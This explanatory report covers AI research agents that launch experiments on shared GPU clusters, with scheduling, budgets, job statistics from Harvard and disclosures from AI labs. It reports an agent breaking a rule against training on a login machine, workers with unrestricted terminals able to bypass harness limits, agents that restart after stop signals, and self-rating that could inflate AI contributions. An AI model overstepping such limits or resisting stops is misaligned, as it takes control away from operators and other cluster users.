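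This rule affects where a job runs, but it doesn't change a team's quota or a job's priority. Better packing leaves room for more jobs, and Borg's other rules determine whose jobs get that room. The rule is a short piece of ordinary code, so engineers can read and test what the agent has changed before they use it.

SchedMate, built by Wang and colleagues, uses language models while the cluster is running. When a user submits a job, a language model reads its source code and picks out details such as the type of AI model, the data and the number of training steps. SchedMate then finds similar past jobs and averages their running times and GPU use to predict those of the new job. The scheduler can use these predictions to order the queue or pack jobs together. Other parts of SchedMate read the logs of running jobs to follow their progress, and restart jobs stopped by hardware or network faults.

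SchedMate reduced the average time from a job's submission to its completion by a factor of 1.91 at best, in tests on a cluster of 128 GPUs and simulations based on records from larger clusters. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026), a survey of such work, found that the size of reported gains depends on whether researchers measured them in a simulator, on a real cluster or in production.

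SchedMate can affect both where a job runs and whose job runs next. If the scheduler favours short jobs and SchedMate predicts two hours for one team's job and ten for another's, the first team's job runs first. A wrong prediction could make a team lose its turn, and the team might never learn why. SchedMate does not set any team's quota or fair share, so people still decide how much compute each team is entitled to. An AI system with permission to change the fair-share weights would have a far greater effect, because it could move one team's jobs behind another's for weeks.

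## How an AI agent launches an experiment

A scheduler treats a job the same way whether a person or an agent submitted it, but the steps before submission can differ. The program around an agent's language model, which engineers often call a harness, runs the model's commands and returns the output. The model, the harness and people each make some of the decisions in any experiment, and published systems divide these decisions quite differently.

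### The steps of the loop

Suppose the researcher with the idea about early code hands her question to an agent, along with 2,000 GPU-hours from her team's budget. The agent would work through a loop like this one:

| Step | What the agent decides | What software or people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Which version of the idea to test next | The researcher has set the question, the measure of success and the budget |
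| Write code | How to change the training program | People may restrict which files the agent can edit |
| Test cheaply | What to check, and how to fix errors | The harness may hold back code that fails a fixed check |
| Submit | How many GPUs to request, and for how long | Quotas cap the request, and the harness may submit the job itself |
| Wait | Usually nothing | The scheduler picks the starting time, and a program reports when the job ends |
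| Read results | What the scores mean | An evaluation program calculates the scores |
| Decide | What to try next, and which waiting jobs to cancel | A fixed rule may keep only improvements, and a person may have to approve a larger run |

Running a short test on one GPU first saves a lot of compute. If the training program has a mistake that makes it crash in the first minute, the test will reveal it using almost no compute. Without the test, the agent would learn of the mistake only after the job had waited for eight GPUs. The test won't catch problems that appear later, such as a program running out of memory after ten hours.

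Waiting doesn't require a model, and each time the model checks the queue it costs money. In all three systems below, ordinary software handles the waiting.

### AlphaLab

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank Morgan Stanley that can run a whole series of experiments without human involvement. A user supplies a dataset and describes the goal in ordinary language. Agents study the data and write the program that will score the experiments, and a separate agent reviews that program for errors. The system then runs up to 50 experiments on four H100 GPUs.

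A language model called the Strategist proposes experiments and cancels those that no longer look useful. Other language models, called Workers, each take a single task: writing an experiment's code, analysing its results, or repairing it after a failure. The Dispatcher, which connects them, is an ordinary Python program that never calls a model. About every 30 seconds, it checks which Slurm jobs have finished, updates its record of the experiments and gives free Workers their next tasks. It also starts another experiment on each GPU that becomes free, so the cluster can stay busy all night unattended.

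Each experiment in AlphaLab passes through five states: queued, implement, execute, analyse and done. "Queued" means the experiment is waiting for a Worker, not for a GPU. A failed experiment goes into a sixth state, fix, in which a Worker reads the error log, changes the code and resubmits it. After two failed repairs, AlphaLab gives up on the experiment. The dashboard splits the process into nine columns, which separate code that a Worker has only written from code that it has also tested.

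When several tasks are waiting, the Dispatcher puts repairs first, analysis second and new experiments last. A repair can keep GPU time that AlphaLab has already used from going to waste, and an analysis gives the Strategist new evidence. This order doesn't depend on scientific promise, so repairing a less promising experiment comes before writing the code for a more promising one.

One AlphaLab campaign tried to improve forecasts of road traffic around San Francisco. A Worker wrote the code for a new forecasting model, ran it for less than a minute on 10 of the 6,034 test cases, checked it on real data and marked it as ready. The Dispatcher then queued it for a GPU. After 15 experiments, the Strategist proposed three more, cancelled four that were waiting, and added a note to a shared file that steered later agents away from one type of model. AlphaLab often cancels experiments. In a campaign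 that trained small language models, it cancelled 14 of 50.

Hogan and colleagues are inconsistent about which component submits jobs. They mostly assign this task to the Dispatcher, but they also list submitting to Slurm among a Worker's duties. Workers have full use of a terminal, so they could submit jobs directly whatever the intended design. Hogan and colleagues list as a limitation of the system its lack of a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what a program can reach.

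In another language-model campaign, a Worker used this freedom to make a repair that introduced a formatting error into the shared evaluation program, and later experiments failed as soon as they started. AlphaLab calls in a supervising agent when more than 40 percent of recent experiments have failed. That agent found and fixed the error, but by then the campaign had used up its budget. The campaign's reported failure rate of 38 percent probably makes it look worse than it was, because the rate counts 17 experiments without a valid score, and 12 of those seem to have been cancelled.

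People could intervene through a chat panel, but Hogan and colleagues chose not to, so that they could compare AlphaLab fairly with other systems. They estimate that redirecting the Strategist would have helped in about one campaign in five, and they suggest that a person check briefly every 15 to 20 experiments.

The campaigns were small by the standards of an AI lab. Each used four GPUs for 12 to 48 hours, or at most 192 GPU-hours, a sixth of the training compute in the early-code example. At that scale, the agents' model calls are a large part of the cost. They came to $150 to $200 per campaign, while renting the GPUs would have cost roughly $100 to $600.

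### LinkedIn's AutoTorch and AutoResearch

Unlike AlphaLab, which had its four GPUs to itself, LinkedIn's agents have to share GPUs with the company's live service. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that can work together or separately. AutoTorch writes new models and rewrites old ones for PyTorch, the software library LinkedIn is moving to. AutoResearch tries to improve models that already work.

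In AutoTorch, an agent first writes the code and tests it on one GPU with a sample of the data. One test trains the model for 30 steps to check whether its errors shrink and its numbers stay stable. If a test fails, the agent receives the error report and tries again. The median run needed four rounds and 6.3 hours. An engineer then reviews the design and must approve it before full training on many GPUs can begin.

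For models converted from TensorFlow, an older library, the software also calculates a score out of 100. More than half of the score depends on how closely the new model's outputs and accuracy match the old one's. A model that scores below 90 can go ahead only if an engineer explicitly approves it. Ray and colleagues have not tested whether 90 is a good threshold.

AutoResearch runs trials without separate approval for each one, under a research plan that fixes the data, the main measure of success, the number of hours, and how many trials can run at once, typically four. Engineers can list ideas to try and changes to avoid. If they suggest no direction, the agent chooses its own. An ordinary Python program submits the trials, records their scores and keeps track of the time. All the trials in a round start from the same model, and the program waits for the last one to finish before it picks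 a winner. If no trial beats the current model, the program keeps it.

This makes the comparison fair but slows the search. If three trials take two hours and the fourth takes eight, three slots stay empty for six hours. AlphaLab would have filled them immediately. However, the GPUs don't have to sit idle, because LinkedIn's agents release them when they have nothing to run.

The GPUs come from a broker, a program that lends out H100s and H200s from a shared pool. The system borrows idle GPUs from the clusters behind LinkedIn's live service and can preempt training jobs when the service needs the GPUs back. The agent runs separately from its training jobs, so it keeps its files and its record of past trials and can continue when GPUs become available again. If the agent needs human help, the software pauses the task, releases the GPUs and messages the responsible team.

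The research plan limits hours and trials, but not GPU-hours. A 72-hour search with four trials running throughout would use 288 GPU-hours if each trial had one GPU, and 2,304 if each had eight. An engineer who wants to know how many GPU-hours a plan could use also needs a limit on the number of GPUs per trial.

AutoTorch completed 92 of 115 runs (80 percent), meaning that it produced a model and trained it in full. Seventy-seven of the completed runs, or about two-thirds of all runs, met LinkedIn's quality requirements. Some runs may have been repeated attempts at the same model. AutoResearch worked on a separate set of 100 production pipelines, the programs that prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It improved the main measure of success for 28 of them, in searches that ran for 48 to 72 hours.

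The team calculated all of these results offline, from stored data rather than from how LinkedIn's members responded to the new models. A model that does well offline can still disappoint in live use. For the 28 improved pipelines, the final comparison used data that the search had not touched, which guards against mistaking a lucky trial for a better model. Ray and colleagues give the size of the gain only for a few selected cases, such as 1.2 percent for one classifier, so some of the 28 improvements may be very small.

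LinkedIn's engineering teams also estimate that moving a model to PyTorch takes two weeks with the agents and eight weeks by hand. These estimates measure calendar time, not hours of work. None of the figures shows how often engineers rejected a design, so it is hard to tell how much requiring their approval affected what ran.

### A single agent over ten weeks

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project at University College Dublin in which one agent was the sole researcher. The agent had to design an image-recognition model under a constraint that ruled out the standard recipes. In about ten weeks, it submitted some 150 jobs to a shared Slurm cluster and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, roughly twice the training compute of the early-code example. Excluding runs that ended within five minutes, the median run took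 2.5 hours, and the longest took six days.

The agent ran one experiment at a time. It read its log of past experiments, proposed a single change, wrote down its reasons, edited the code and submitted a job. It then had to stop working until a small script detected that the job had ended and restarted it. The agent read the score, kept the change if the score beat the previous best, and otherwise undid the change.

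People chose the question, the compute budget and the rules, and decided when to move to harder datasets. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, from the first brief to the decision to stop, and say that none of them determined an individual experiment. They also report spending one to two hours a day watching for problems while the project was active. If it was active every day, that comes to 70 to 140 hours. The agent chose its own experiments, but people supervised it much more closely than the list of nine interventions suggests.

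One written rule barred the agent from training models on the cluster's login machine, the shared computer where users edit files and submit jobs. Heavy work there slows the machine for everyone and bypasses the scheduler, Slurm. The agent broke the rule early in the project. The paper mentions one violation in one place and two attempts in another. The researchers then installed a script that rejected any training command outside a Slurm job, which solved the problem.

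The agent also sometimes mistook a waiting job for a running one and misinterpreted its results. The researchers fixed this in much the same way, by putting a script between the agent and Slurm that could report a job only as queued, running or finished.

The rule about keeping or undoing changes strongly affected which experiments the agent launched. The agent's first accepted change accounted for 21.4 of the 26.9 percentage points of accuracy it gained on the first dataset. Later, it kept submitting variations on its best model even though 29 experiments in a row produced only six small improvements. Its success rate recovered after people gave it access to research papers and encouraged it to change the model's code. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5 to 76 percent. Because several things changed at once and the study covers only one agent and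 one problem, it can't show which change mattered most.

In the final phase, 18 experiments produced two improvements totaling 0.26 percentage points. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it needed a different approach, but its next proposal was usually another small variation. People eventually ended the project. The loop had no rule for stopping the agent when further experiments were no longer worthwhile. AlphaLab has such a rule, which ends a campaign after 20 consecutive experiments without improvement, but every campaign used up its budget first.

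### Where the limits are enforced

The rule about the login machine began as an instruction and was later built into software. Designers can write any limit on an agent into its instructions, build it into the harness, or enforce it on the cluster, outside the agent's control.

Instructions are easy to change and can express goals that are hard to program, such as bolder experiments. But they work only if the model follows them, and an agent can follow an instruction without achieving its purpose. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated GPUs, which replay recorded training runs at their original speed. In one task, an agent had to choose among nine optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's numbers during training. Results from the first half hour of each optimizer's training were enough to rule out eight of them under the stated requirements.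 Claude Opus 5.5 still ran all 50 available jobs to the end. Its GPUs were busy 93 percent of the time, but it took 19 hours to reach the right answer, compared with four for a careful schedule.

Across eight models, agents spent 52 percent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. Another 22 percent went to unneeded runs, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26 percent. When agents were told to keep every GPU busy, the share of unneeded work rose from 21 to 26 percent. Giving them a job scheduler raised it to 25 percent.

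Combining planning with ordinary code worked much better. The agent first wrote a plan that listed the jobs and the early results that would make some of them unnecessary. The code then started and stopped jobs according to the plan, and called the agent only when a result needed judgement. This removed more than 80 percent of the extra time across five models. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which waste persisted, so their percentages don't show how much compute agents waste in general. On simple lists of jobs, adding one sentence to the instructions was often enough.

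A harness can enforce a limit without the model's cooperation, as long as the agent cannot bypass it. AlphaLab's harness allows two repairs, but a Worker with a terminal could in principle launch a third attempt itself. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of published papers, prevents this by giving the agent only one tool that can reach a GPU. Before granting each request, the harness calculates the most GPU time it could use and refuses if that exceeds the remaining budget. For example, if an agent with 20 GPU-hours left asked for eight GPUs for three hours, the harness would refuse because the job could use 24 GPU-hours, even if it would have finished in two hours. GPUs that the agent holds while it is thinking also count against its budget, which gives it a reason to release them.

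*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, keeps the budget outside the agent. The services that carry out the agent's work check what is left before each call, and they stop a training run once the budget is gone. In the same example, the job could presumably start. It would finish if it needed only two hours, but if it needed all three, it would stop after two and a half and might leave nothing useful. This method allows some jobs that RECLAIM's would turn away even though they would have fit within the budget, but it risks wasting compute on jobs that never finish.

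Cluster limits apply to agents and people alike. In Dublin, a per-user limit held the agent to two GPUs per job in its largest experiments. Such limits are hard to evade, but they restrict only the amount of computing power used, whatever its purpose. If a test of early code and an experiment that nobody approved both request eight GPUs for 24 hours, a quota applies equally to both. Allowing the test while blocking the experiment requires either instructions to the agent or a person or program that checks what each job is for.

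In Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026), agents choose what to investigate, while a separate controller starts, pauses and ends their jobs. The controller bases these decisions on the available processors, the remaining budget and whether the results so far show progress. This could reduce the compute used on unpromising ideas. It also gives the controller some influence over the research, because an idea that takes a long time to show results may lose its processors before it does.

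Users can also add their own software on top of a scheduler without an administrator's permission. In *RASER*, Attar-Khorasani, Lieber and Ghiasvand (2026) built such a layer for Slurm at TU Dresden. It starts a group of agents that take tasks from a shared list, so faster agents complete more tasks. In their tests, 15 agents finished 60 tasks in an average of 26.7 minutes, compared with 43.7 minutes when each agent had four fixed tasks. The tasks involved fixing software, not training models.

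RASER must still work within Slurm's limits, but its purpose is to keep agents running. If Slurm signals an agent to stop, the agent saves its work and RASER puts its job back in the queue. If an agent crashes, RASER restarts it. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues sent stop signals at random moments, and the agents kept resuming until they had finished every task. If an operator used the same signal to stop an agent permanently, the agent would probably start running again later.

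## How many jobs agents submit and what this does to the queue

The agent in Dublin submitted about 150 jobs in ten weeks, or roughly two a day. That would add very little to the load on a large cluster, but thousands of agents working for hundreds of people could add far more. The best public figures on how many jobs agents submit come from Harvard. AI labs have published figures on how much their agents work, but these don't show who submitted the jobs.

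### The Harvard measurements

Zheng and colleagues collected records from Harvard's FASRC cluster over 26 days, from July 7 to August 1, 2026. The cluster has about 2,000 GPUs and 122,000 CPU cores, the ordinary processors that handle work such as simulations. In total, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, or about 270,000 a day. The jobs used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. The GPU figure is about 58 percent of what the cluster could have supplied if every GPU was available throughout.

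Agents and people share accounts, so the researchers could not distinguish between them using the scheduler's records alone. They also monitored the login machines with two programs. One recorded everything running every five minutes. A lighter one checked five times a second, mainly for programs started from a terminal or by a known agent.

Every program on such a machine has a parent, the program that started it. The researchers labelled activity agent-driven if its chain of parents led back to a recognised agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and human if the chain led back to a terminal with no agent along the way. They left out everything else. A job that a researcher submits by typing the command herself would therefore count as human, even if an agent wrote all the code.

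Agents made up 19.5 percent of the observed users but submitted 55.8 percent of the jobs. They used 42.7 percent of GPU-hours and 29.1 percent of CPU core-hours. The average agent submitted about five times as many jobs as the average other user and used about three times as many GPU-hours. Each agent job used about 40 percent fewer GPU-hours on average.

These ratios don't show that agents caused people to submit more jobs, because the two groups of users may differ in other ways, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A student who trains hundreds of small models has more reason to adopt an agent than one who runs a single long simulation, and she would probably have submitted more jobs anyway. Comparing the same people before and after they adopted agents would help separate the two effects, but the study covers less than a month.

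The pattern does not seem to depend on one company's product. Claude Code had the largest share of agent users and jobs, but people also used Codex, Cursor and Copilot, and GPU-hours were spread more evenly among the products than CPU core-hours were.

### Which jobs the shares include

It is unclear whether the 55.8 percent covers only jobs that agents launched or every job from people who use agents. Zheng and colleagues attribute the jobs to "users running coding agents" in their abstract but to "agents" later on. Their method could trace an individual command to the program that issued it, and they compare agent-submitted with human-submitted jobs, which suggests that the figure covers only jobs launched by agents. But they also sort users into agent users and human users, and they take GPU-hours from scheduler records that list only the account, which suggests that it covers every job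 from agent users.

The difference could determine whether agents or people submit most of the jobs. If the figure includes every job from people who use agents, and those people submitted a quarter of their jobs by hand, agents launched about 42 percent of the total. The safest conclusion is that a fifth of users, all of whom ran agents, accounted for more than half of the jobs. The share that agents launched themselves may be lower, or somewhat higher if the monitoring failed to recognise some agents.

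Job arrays also make the 55.8 percent figure uncertain. An array is a single request that starts many similar jobs, such as 1,000 copies of a program with different settings. The study distinguishes submissions, which count an array once, from jobs, which count every copy, but it calls the 55.8 percent a share of "job submissions" in one place and of "submitted jobs" in another. The two counts could give quite different results, because a person can start 10,000 jobs with one command.

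Harvard's cluster is also a poor stand-in for a frontier AI lab, which builds the most capable models. A training run on 100,000 GPUs, roughly the scale OpenAI reported for Astra, uses as many GPU-hours in just over seven hours as the whole Harvard cluster used in 26 days. Lab researchers may rely on agents more heavily than Harvard's users do, and they can use models that nobody outside the company has. But a few very large runs take up much of a lab's compute, so agents could submit nearly all of its jobs and still account for a small part of its GPU-hours.

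### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents' total running time had been below people's working time. A workday here means eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. Actual use is much less even, because a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once.

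The figure measures running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its data cover most but not all agent use. Agents still needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

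Agents themselves use a lot of compute. The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At the cloud price of $2 an hour, $600 would rent an H100 for 300 hours and $7,000 for 3,500 hours, the latter enough to train the six models in the early-code test three times. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's own costs may be well below its customer prices. Unless a lab keeps separate chips for agents and experiments, running agents leaves fewer processors for experiments.

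The number of experiments per active experimenter, OpenAI's closest measure of cluster use, rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise correlated with greater use of Codex, its coding agent, but that its available compute also grew significantly. If a lab doubles its GPUs, its researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same size without help from agents. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of experiments or how many of them agents launched.

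Some of the agents' work may have reduced the number of failed jobs. OpenAI staff say that agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Monitoring runs was among the activities for which agent use grew notably between January and August. An agent that finds the cause of a crash can save a researcher from submitting the same broken job again, so more agent activity could sometimes mean fewer jobs.

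Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead rates how much of each kind of research and development work Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the share of work at the "leads" level rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

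Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic made the index by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude did much of the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the index, and work that leaves few written records may be hard to rate at all.

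Even a perfectly accurate index would not show agents' share of jobs. An agent could lead an evaluation that needs three jobs or a search over settings that needs three thousand. Even work at the "collaborates" level may involve a huge number of agent submissions if a researcher plans every experiment and has Claude submit the jobs.

Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, as Soni reported for Reuters. If each agent submitted one job a day, the total would be 30,000 jobs a day, about a ninth of the Harvard cluster's daily total. At one job an hour, it would be 720,000 a day, more than two and a half times Harvard's total. Many of the agents may have been writing or reviewing software without using Anthropic's cluster.

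*Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in Business Today, gives later figures from Anthropic that are closer to OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. Agents' combined hours passed human hours in March 2026. By August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. But agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 times as many hours as people worked. The two companies may also define an agent's working time differently, so the figures don't necessarily mean that Anthropic uses agents twice as much as OpenAI.

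Neither OpenAI's post nor the press accounts of Anthropic's gives the share of jobs that agents submit, and no other lab appears to have published it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much more information. METR, an independent research organisation that studies AI risk, received internal data from Anthropic on condition that the company could remove confidential material from the published report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

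METR's public summary of the data lists training compute, code output, spending on agents over time and about 15 staff interviews, according to thezvi's newsletter article on the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list doesn't include job counts, though Anthropic withheld the detailed version. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would seriously slow Anthropic's progress over the following year, but it was not confident about this. Even if METR is right, individual researchers could still wait hours for their jobs to start.

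### Short jobs, cancellations and status checks

The Harvard data show how agents' use of a cluster differs from people's:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
| Median running time of a job | 193 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Jobs that finished within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs that finished within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
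| Median gap between cancellations | 3.2 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Median time from one submission to the next, after checking and editing | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Status queries per job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs sent to the test queue | 1.07% | 0.29% |

The difference in running time is largest among jobs that last less than a minute and almost disappears by five minutes. Agents seem to add a great many very short jobs to an otherwise ordinary mix. Most of these are probably trials, in which the agent checks that a script runs or that its settings work before it starts a full run.

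Agents also went from one submission, through checking and editing, to the next more quickly than people did. They completed 37.5 percent of these loops within ten minutes, compared with 24.7 percent for people. Within three hours, the figures were 91.3 and 88.8 percent. Agents also work through nights and weekends, so they can fit more loops into a week than a person can.

An agent's speed at editing code saves proportionally less time when jobs wait long for processors or take long to run. In the Dublin project, Safdar and Saadeldin found that the wait in the queue was often the longest part of an experiment, while the agent edited the code in less than a minute. If a researcher edits her code for 20 minutes, then waits two hours for a job that runs for two and a half, an agent that edits in one minute shortens the whole cycle by less than 7 percent. If the job starts at once and runs for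 three minutes, the agent shortens the cycle from 23 minutes to four.

This may explain why agents sent a larger share of their jobs than people did to the test queue, which clusters set aside for quick trials. That share was still only about one job in 93. Zheng and colleagues also report that agents were 2.285 times overrepresented in this queue relative to their presence on the whole cluster. The baseline for that figure can't be their 55.8 percent share of jobs, because 2.285 times 55.8 percent is more than 100 percent. If the two rates in the table apply to the same jobs as the 55.8 percent, agents submitted about four-fifths of the jobs in the test queue.

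On the same assumption, agents accounted for about 85 percent of all cancellations. Cancelling a bad job early saves compute. If an agent notices a mistake two minutes into a 24-hour run on eight GPUs and stops it, the cluster gets back nearly 192 GPU-hours. Some of the cancelled jobs had not started, so they used no GPU time. Most cancellations led to a resubmission, which fits a pattern of trial and correction.

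Agents also responded better than people when a job ran out of memory, a common type of failure. They resubmitted the job with the same memory request only 3 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people. But they did not keep what they learned. Among agent users who had failures, 57 percent had at least one that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion, a median of 9.1 hours later. A new session usually starts without the previous one's notes, so another job has to fail before the agent rediscovers the problem.

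All this activity adds to the load on the scheduler, which has to process every submission, cancellation and query. Harvard's computing staff had already noticed frequent rises in load from rapid trial and error. Many agents check in a tight loop whether a job has finished. An agent that checks every ten seconds during a six-hour wait sends 2,160 queries about one job. Among the heaviest users, agents sent up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did.

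Zheng and colleagues expect this traffic to grow faster than the number of jobs. The average of 3.18 queries per job doesn't support this by itself, because traffic would grow only in proportion to jobs if that average stayed constant. Traffic would grow faster if agents checked each job more often as they submitted more of them. The figure for the heaviest users is some evidence of this, but it comes from a single month.

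Agents also put load on the shared file system. For each job submitted, they ran about 28 times as many commands for reading and editing files as people did. Many agents searching large folders at once can slow file access for everyone, including jobs that already have their GPUs. Some agents also broke the cluster's rules, for instance by doing heavy work on machines or in queues meant for lighter use.

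The study doesn't report whether people's jobs waited longer because of agents. Agents may have used many GPU-hours at night that would otherwise have been wasted. If so, their 42.7 percent share affected other users less than you might assume from its size. Agents may also have filled the queue at busy times. Separating these effects would require hourly waiting times for agents' jobs and people's jobs, preferably including data from before agents became common.

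### Competition between teams and within them

Under a fair-share rule, submitting more jobs does not by itself give a team more compute, because priority depends on how much compute the team has used. For example, two teams might have equal shares of a 100-GPU cluster where every job needs one GPU for one hour. Team A's agents have 10,000 jobs waiting, while team B's researchers have 200 and keep adding more as those finish. If fair share outweighs the other factors in the queue, each team gets about 50 GPUs over time, because whenever team A gets ahead, its priority falls and team B's jobs go first.

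This protection lasts only as long as team B has jobs waiting. If its researchers go home and their 200 jobs run out, team A's agents can take all 100 GPUs overnight. This is a reasonable trade for team B, because fair share counts the night's use and gives team A's agents a lower priority in the morning.

People inside team A have less protection. Suppose the cluster starts each team's jobs in order of arrival, and one member's agent has 400 jobs waiting when a colleague submits one by hand. Team A's 50 GPUs start about 50 jobs an hour, so the colleague waits roughly eight hours. Without the agent's jobs, she would wait an hour at most. Team A's total looks the same in both cases, and nobody in team B would notice the difference.

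Whether an agent's jobs delay a teammate's depends on how the scheduler ranks members of the same team. Harvard's cluster applies fair share to whole research groups, so a person and a colleague's agent can share the same priority. Slurm's Fair Tree method also ranks members within a team, and would put the person ahead of the colleague's agent if she had used less compute recently. But Fair Tree can't help when a researcher's own agent has filled the queue, because the agent's 400 jobs and her one urgent job come from the same account. She can lower the priority of the agent's jobs, or instruct the agent to do so, but only if she thinks of it before she needs the GPUs.

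The number of jobs can still affect other teams through backfilling. Slurm examines only a limited number of waiting jobs in each round, so enough tiny jobs at the front can keep it from reaching a job further back that would have fitted an idle gap.

A shared account makes it harder to know what is running, which is one of the tests of control. A research leader who looks at the queue sees 401 jobs under one name and can't tell which of them a person wanted. Zheng and colleagues warn that agents often leave no record of why they changed the code or which run produced a given result. Someone who checks the work later may be unable to find the run behind a published figure among the many abandoned ones.

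### Proposed remedies

Zheng and colleagues reject both banning agents and treating them like any other user. A ban would be hard to enforce because agents use the same commands and files as people, and it would give up the benefits of agents. Treating them the same as other users would let the problems grow as more people adopt agents. The study's proposals are mostly open research questions, and the researchers did not test them on the cluster.

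Event notices are probably the easiest to adopt. The scheduler would notify an agent when its job starts, fails or finishes, so in the six-hour example two or three messages would replace 2,160 queries. A notice can leave out information the agent needs, such as whether a training run's scores have stopped improving while the program is still working. The agent would then have to read the job's log, but it could do that every half hour without contacting the scheduler. The Dublin agent worked in a similar way, stopping after each submission until a script restarted it.

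Faster service for trial jobs would help both agents and people, but an agent could abuse it by labeling a long run as a trial or splitting it into short pieces that each get priority. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the scheduler limit the size and length of trials and withdraw the privilege from users who misuse it. A limit on how many trials can run at once is especially useful, because splitting a job doesn't get around it. If each user may run two one-GPU trials at a time, no user can take more than 48 GPU-hours a day for trials, whether each lasts one minute or ten.

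Even under that limit, 300 users running two trials each around the clock would occupy 600 GPUs, nearly a third of Harvard's total. One-minute trials would also produce up to 2,880 jobs per user each day, so the cluster would need a separate limit on submissions. The submission limit would be hard to set, because one low enough to reduce the scheduler's load could make a researcher with a good reason to test 500 settings wait until the next day.

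Another proposal is to run the agents themselves as jobs. At Harvard, the median agent process was 7.5 days old, compared with 3.6 days for processes run by humans. A login machine may need to restart within that time, and an agent that loses its memory could submit the same experiments again. Attar-Khorasani and colleagues have shown that Slurm can manage agents through its job arrays, without new scheduling software. The processors that an agent program occupies then appear in the scheduler's records and count against its team's fair share. If the language model behind the agent runs elsewhere, most of the agent's own compute would still not be counted.

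Agents could also request resources more carefully. Across all the Harvard jobs, including those submitted by people, only 21 percent used both a GPU's computing power and its memory heavily, while 44 percent used both lightly. Better requests might therefore free more capacity than a limit on the number of jobs would. *Diamond Agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a description of the work and estimates the smallest and largest sensible requests. Its evaluation counted extra resources as useful only if each doubling made the job at least 1.25 times as fast and passed a test of efficiency. The sizing tests covered 33 completed jobs of three kinds, which is far less variety than a lab's queue contains.

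Giving agents separate identities would most directly address competition inside a team. Zheng and colleagues argue that clusters should recognise agents as a distinct kind of user, with their own interfaces and policies. Team A could then use fair share, instead of a fixed limit, to give its people 20 of its 50 GPUs and its agents 30. The colleague's single job would go ahead of the agent's 400 because the team's people had used little of their share. When people had nothing to run, the agents could use all 50 GPUs. The research leader would also see at once how much of the queue came from agents.

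People and agents would both have reasons to mislabel jobs. If agents' jobs had lower priority, a researcher in a hurry could copy her agent's script and submit it herself. If they had higher priority, she could send her own jobs through the agent. An agent with access to her account might also submit jobs under her name because that was faster. To prevent this, the cluster's operators would have to give each agent its own login and no access to the researcher's, which takes more work than labeling jobs.

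## Who chooses which experiments are worth running

Separate logins for agents would show which jobs they submitted, but not who decided that those experiments were worth the GPU time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that this decision becomes more important as agents take over the rest of the work. Writing the code and running an experiment now take almost no human time at Anthropic but still use compute, so researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running.

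### Cheap proposals and scarce GPUs

The argument depends on the number of proposals growing faster than compute. The team with 800 GPUs for a quarter could run about 1,500 experiments the size of the early-code test. If its members propose 2,000 ideas, it can test three-quarters of them, and a poor choice does little harm. If agents propose 100,000, it can test only 1.5 percent, and its results depend heavily on which ones it picks. Anthropic reports that employees working with its models have produced far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue, but it gives no count.

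Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental and depends largely on how fast a lab can run experiments and how many it can run at once. More compute could make the choice of experiments matter less if most reasonable ideas work about equally well, because a lab with enough GPUs could pick among them almost at random. But if only ten of the 100,000 ideas are any good, a random choice of 1,500 would miss all ten about 86 percent of the time, and doubling the team's GPUs would lower that only to 74 percent.

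Better predictions of which ideas will work could rule out weak ones before they use much GPU time. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. But a system that was trained for the task and could look up published papers scored well above chance and beat human experts.

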